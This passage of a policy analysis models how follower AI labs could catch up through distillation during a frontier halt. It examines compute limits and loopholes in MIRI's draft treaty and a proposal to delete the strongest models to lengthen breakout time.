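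The numbers here are illustrative, with a starting point suggested by measured lags. Suppose the leaders gain 14 points a year and the follower stays 7 points, or six months, behind. To keep pace, the follower must also gain 14 points a year, so k × 7 + r = 14. Many pairs of k and r fit. A follower that gets all its gains from its teacher has r = 0 and k = 2. One that gets half from its own work has r = 7 and k = 1. One that needs no teacher has r = 14 and k = 0. All three would look the same from outside before a halt.

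Now freeze the leaders. If r is above zero and below 14, the follower draws level after

7 × ln(14 / r) / (14 − r) years

With r = 7, this is ln 2, or 0.69 years (about eight months). The table gives results for five followers, each 7 points behind when the halt began.

| Gain from own work, per year | Time to reach the frozen teacher | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Gets ever closer but never arrives | 0.9 behind | Less than 0.1 behind |
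| 1.4 points | 15 months | 0.5 behind | 2.4 ahead |
| 3.5 points | 11 months | 0.3 ahead | 7.3 ahead |
| 7 points | 8 months | 2.1 ahead | 16 ahead |
| 14 points | 6 months | 7 ahead | 35 ahead |

A follower that does no work of its own approaches the teacher's level and then stops improving. In the next three rows, the follower passes the teacher but then improves more slowly than it did before the halt. In the last row, it never depended on the teacher, so the halt doesn't slow it.

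The first four followers are only about 3 points apart after a year, which is less than the uncertainty in K3's preliminary score. After three years they are 16 points apart. A government that checked on its rivals after the first year might see them catching up but not know whether they were about to stop improving. It would learn more from how fast they improved after catching up.

The model probably overstates r in some ways. Part of a follower's "own work" is applying ideas that the leaders published or revealed in their products, and a halt would cut off that supply. The follower may also never absorb everything the teacher knows. But r could also rise, because a frozen model that stays on sale can write code, clean data and help with experiments. If that help raised r from 3.5 to 7 points a year, the follower's lead after three years would be 16 points instead of 7.

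The result also depends on treating the two sources as separate amounts to be added. Distillation may instead cut the compute a follower needs by some factor, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest. In that case, the follower in the earlier example, with a tenth of the leaders' chips, a four-fold saving from distillation, and effective compute that grows ten-fold a year, would match the leaders just under five months after a freeze. Distillation can't reduce the compute needed for abilities that no teacher has, so the follower would then stall near the frozen frontier for about seven months, until its own effective compute matched what the leaders had used. From then on, 12 months after the freeze, it would advance beyond the frontier at full speed.

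The tenfold growth is again an assumption, and part of it came from the leaders' ideas. Even so, the example is a reason not to treat a stall as proof that a follower has reached its limit.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, until they know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for that purpose. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its technical body's decisions.

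Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This matches the last row of the table, in which the follower loses nothing when its teacher stops improving. If Chinese companies depend on American models as heavily as Washington believes, catching up should take them longer.

The draft would cap everyone's training compute but allow companies to go on running the models they already have. It sets three limits:

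- **10²⁴ FLOP.** Nobody may train a model with more than this.
- **10²³ FLOP.** Nobody may use more than this in a run that trains a model further after pretraining. All further training of models that existed before the agreement falls under this limit.
- **10²² FLOP.** A developer must report any run above this before starting it. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.

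The usual rule for training compute shows how much distillation fits under these limits.

| Training run | FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter student, 4 billion tokens | 8 × 10²⁰ | Allowed without a report |
| 32-billion-parameter student, 400 billion tokens | 8 × 10²² | Allowed if the inspectors approve |
| Student the size of R1, 400 billion tokens | 9 × 10²² | Allowed if the inspectors approve |
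| 32-billion-parameter student, 600 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | Banned as further training |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

The first run uses a dataset the size of the one used to distill R1 into Qwen models. It takes less than a tenth of the compute that would require a report. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside monitored facilities, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, they could finish this run in about 14 hours. The second run is a hundred times larger and uses as much text as Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained from Claude by February 2026, according to the upper estimate. It would need approval but would be under the limit.

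The limit on further training leaves less room for RL. A model the size of R1 uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate a 10,000-token attempt and train on it, so the limit would allow about 34 million attempts, roughly six times as many as R1-Zero made. Epoch AI's totals for V3 and R1 imply that R1's later training took around 7 × 10²³ FLOP, much more than the limit allows, but this figure is unreliable because it is the difference between two rough totals. Leading laboratories now do far more RL than DeepSeek did in early 2025.

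A cap of this kind would therefore hardly affect imitation, but it would restrict the training that lets a student overtake its teacher. In the catch-up model, k would stay about the same while r fell. Followers could still match the models on sale but would find it harder to pass them, which is a better result for supporters of a halt than the lack of limits on distillation might suggest.

But distillation would weaken the cap itself. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold partly because they expected better algorithms and data to make models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time an agreement began. Frontier models that stayed on sale would keep supplying better data after that. If distillation cut the compute needed to a quarter, a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained without distillation on 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about what R1 took. Scher and colleagues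 put algorithmic progress at three-fold a year, so a four-fold saving would be worth about 15 months of that progress.

### What the draft leaves out

None of the draft's 15 articles mentions distillation or treats text written by a larger model differently from other training data, but some provisions could still apply. Developers would have to give the technical body all the data for any run above 10²² FLOP, so its staff might notice that the text came from a stronger model. Such runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could leave distillation off that list, because the draft's definition of training methods includes "data curation" and "data generation". It could also order a pause if a student model turned out to be worryingly capable.

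The draft also restricts research into methods that would dramatically reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". A new way of distilling might qualify, but calling every use of distillation restricted research would be hard to justify, because training a model on another's answers is an old and widely used method.

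These powers over individual runs apply only above 10²² FLOP, and the most familiar kind of distillation takes less. Lowering that threshold would bring more runs under inspection. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the head of the technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days, after which the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve the change. But a threshold low enough to catch an 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP run would also cover a great deal of ordinary academic work.

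The cap could also count the teacher's training compute as part of the student's. Any model distilled from a frontier model would then break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, however small the student. This would match the purpose of the cap better, since the student benefits from the larger run. It would be hard to apply, because most recent web pages include some AI-written text and inspectors would have to decide how much was too much. They would also learn of a small run only if somebody reported it. It would be more practical to apply the rule only to runs above 10²² FLOP, and to count only text that a developer had deliberately collected from a larger model.

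MIRI has already closed one loophole in the draft. A developer could have spread a secret training run over many small clusters, each below the limit for monitoring. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the April change, which limits unmonitored clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of memory in addition to limiting their speed. This also limits which teacher models someone could run in secret. A model with R1's 670 billion parameters would fit at one byte per parameter, but one with K3's 2.8 trillion would not fit even at half a byte. The memory limit does not restrict text bought through an API or produced openly at a monitored facility, where running existing models would be legal.

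A different version of the draft, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, is looser in one respect because the international agency's silence can count as approval. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days to a report of a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the run is approved unless the agency has asked for more time. An overworked agency could therefore let a large distillation run go ahead without anyone having looked at the data.

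Countries outside the agreement would not have to follow any of these limits. MIRI argues that the coalition could still hold them back by controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. In their notes on the draft, Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could also stop non-members from using AI models through APIs. That would remove an important source of outputs to train on, but the companies accused of distilling Claude were already barred from using it. The ban would work only if providers could recognise customers who hide behind resellers.

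### Deleting models to gain time

A September 2026 proposal would limit chips and also delete some of the strongest models. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb so that inspectors would have time to notice a violation and governments would have time to respond.

In AI, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones, meaning models that can do AI research without people or help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons. The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years. Forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain that an estimated three years might turn out to be one, and large institutions can't be expected to react in much less than a year.

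Existing models already speed up the development of their successors, so progress may accelerate as developers approach the dangerous level. A permitted model could be harmless and still leave a rule-breaker only a few months from a dangerous one, so the proposal would delete at least GPT-6, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Governments could trade models against chips, for example by keeping a stronger model but allowing each developer fewer chips. If a more efficient training method leaked, they could order further deletions. If someone released a dangerous open-weight model, which nobody could withdraw, they could reduce the number of chips allowed instead.

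Distillation is part of the argument for deleting strong models. A strong model shortens breakout time for its owner and for anyone who can train on its outputs, so deleting it should push everyone's starting point back. According to the proposal, though, deletion can't push that starting point back further than the best open-weight model.

The proposal's author thought that AI able to do its own research was one to two years away at the current pace, and that the best open-weight models were six to eight months behind the closed ones. A developer starting from those open models and progressing at the same pace would therefore need about 18 to 32 months. Deleting every stronger closed model would reach the low end of the two-to-three-year target only if the longer estimates were right. Most of the extra time would have to come from limiting chips.

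"Starting point" is also ambiguous. Deleting Fable would remove a teacher, but a student already trained on its outputs would keep its abilities. A Chinese laboratory whose model was six months behind the deleted models might then have the strongest model in the world. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require deleting the best students too, which is impossible once a student's weights are public.

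Unlike withdrawing a model from sale, deleting every copy of its weights would stop the owner from distilling from them in secret, spies from stealing them, and a later government from putting the model back on the market. But weights are files, and no inspector can prove that nobody kept a copy. Delay also makes the proposal more disruptive. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by November, so a government that adopted the plan now would have to take away newer models on which more customers rely.

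### Why followers might stop near the frozen models

Besides training text, followers learn from the leaders which ideas work. Once OpenAI had released o1, for example, followers knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the cost, and did not have to try every other idea that might have worked. If the leaders stopped, followers would lose this guidance just as they ran out of better teachers.

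They would then have to push the frontier forward themselves, with much less compute for experiments than the leaders have. They have never had to do this, so their past rate of progress is weak evidence of how well they would manage. In the catch-up model, r might drop sharply just as the student reached its teacher.

RL can take a student past its teacher most easily where software can check the answers. In other subjects, the best available judge of an answer might be the frozen model. A follower could therefore move ahead of the frozen models in mathematics and programming but stay close to them in most other fields.

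The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 somewhat supports this view, but it may have been only a temporary setback while the company replaced the missing data.

### Why they might carry on

The argument that followers would keep improving depends on much weaker assumptions. In the catch-up model, if followers make any steady gain from their own work, they eventually surpass a frozen teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without a stronger model's help, and Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in November despite the leaders' improved defences.

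Followers could also reach the frozen level by repeating what the leaders had done, using known methods, once they had enough chips. If a follower started with a tenth of the leaders' training compute and tripled it every year, it would match the compute used for the frozen models in about two years. After that, it could train larger models than anyone had trained before.

If a frozen model stayed on sale, a rival could still use it to write training code and run experiments, much as Alibaba's staff allegedly used Claude, long after learning all it could from the model's answers. The September proposal would delete models partly to prevent this, on the grounds that a strong model can be used to build its successor.

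The halted companies would also have researchers with less to do, and some would probably take their knowledge to companies or countries that had not stopped. To address this risk, MIRI's draft allows inspectors to interview people who have worked on restricted research and to track where they work. Scher and colleagues point to a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, so they would have less reason to help other countries build weapons.

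If a halt binds only the leading companies, this second argument is stronger. Freezing the strongest models would slow the followers' progress, perhaps a lot, but they would not stay below the frozen models for long unless their progress nearly stopped. The first argument gains strength if followers' compute is also capped, because larger training runs, RL and experiments all need chips. Distillation needs very few, so even under an effective cap, many developers could probably catch up with the frozen models, but far fewer could pass them.
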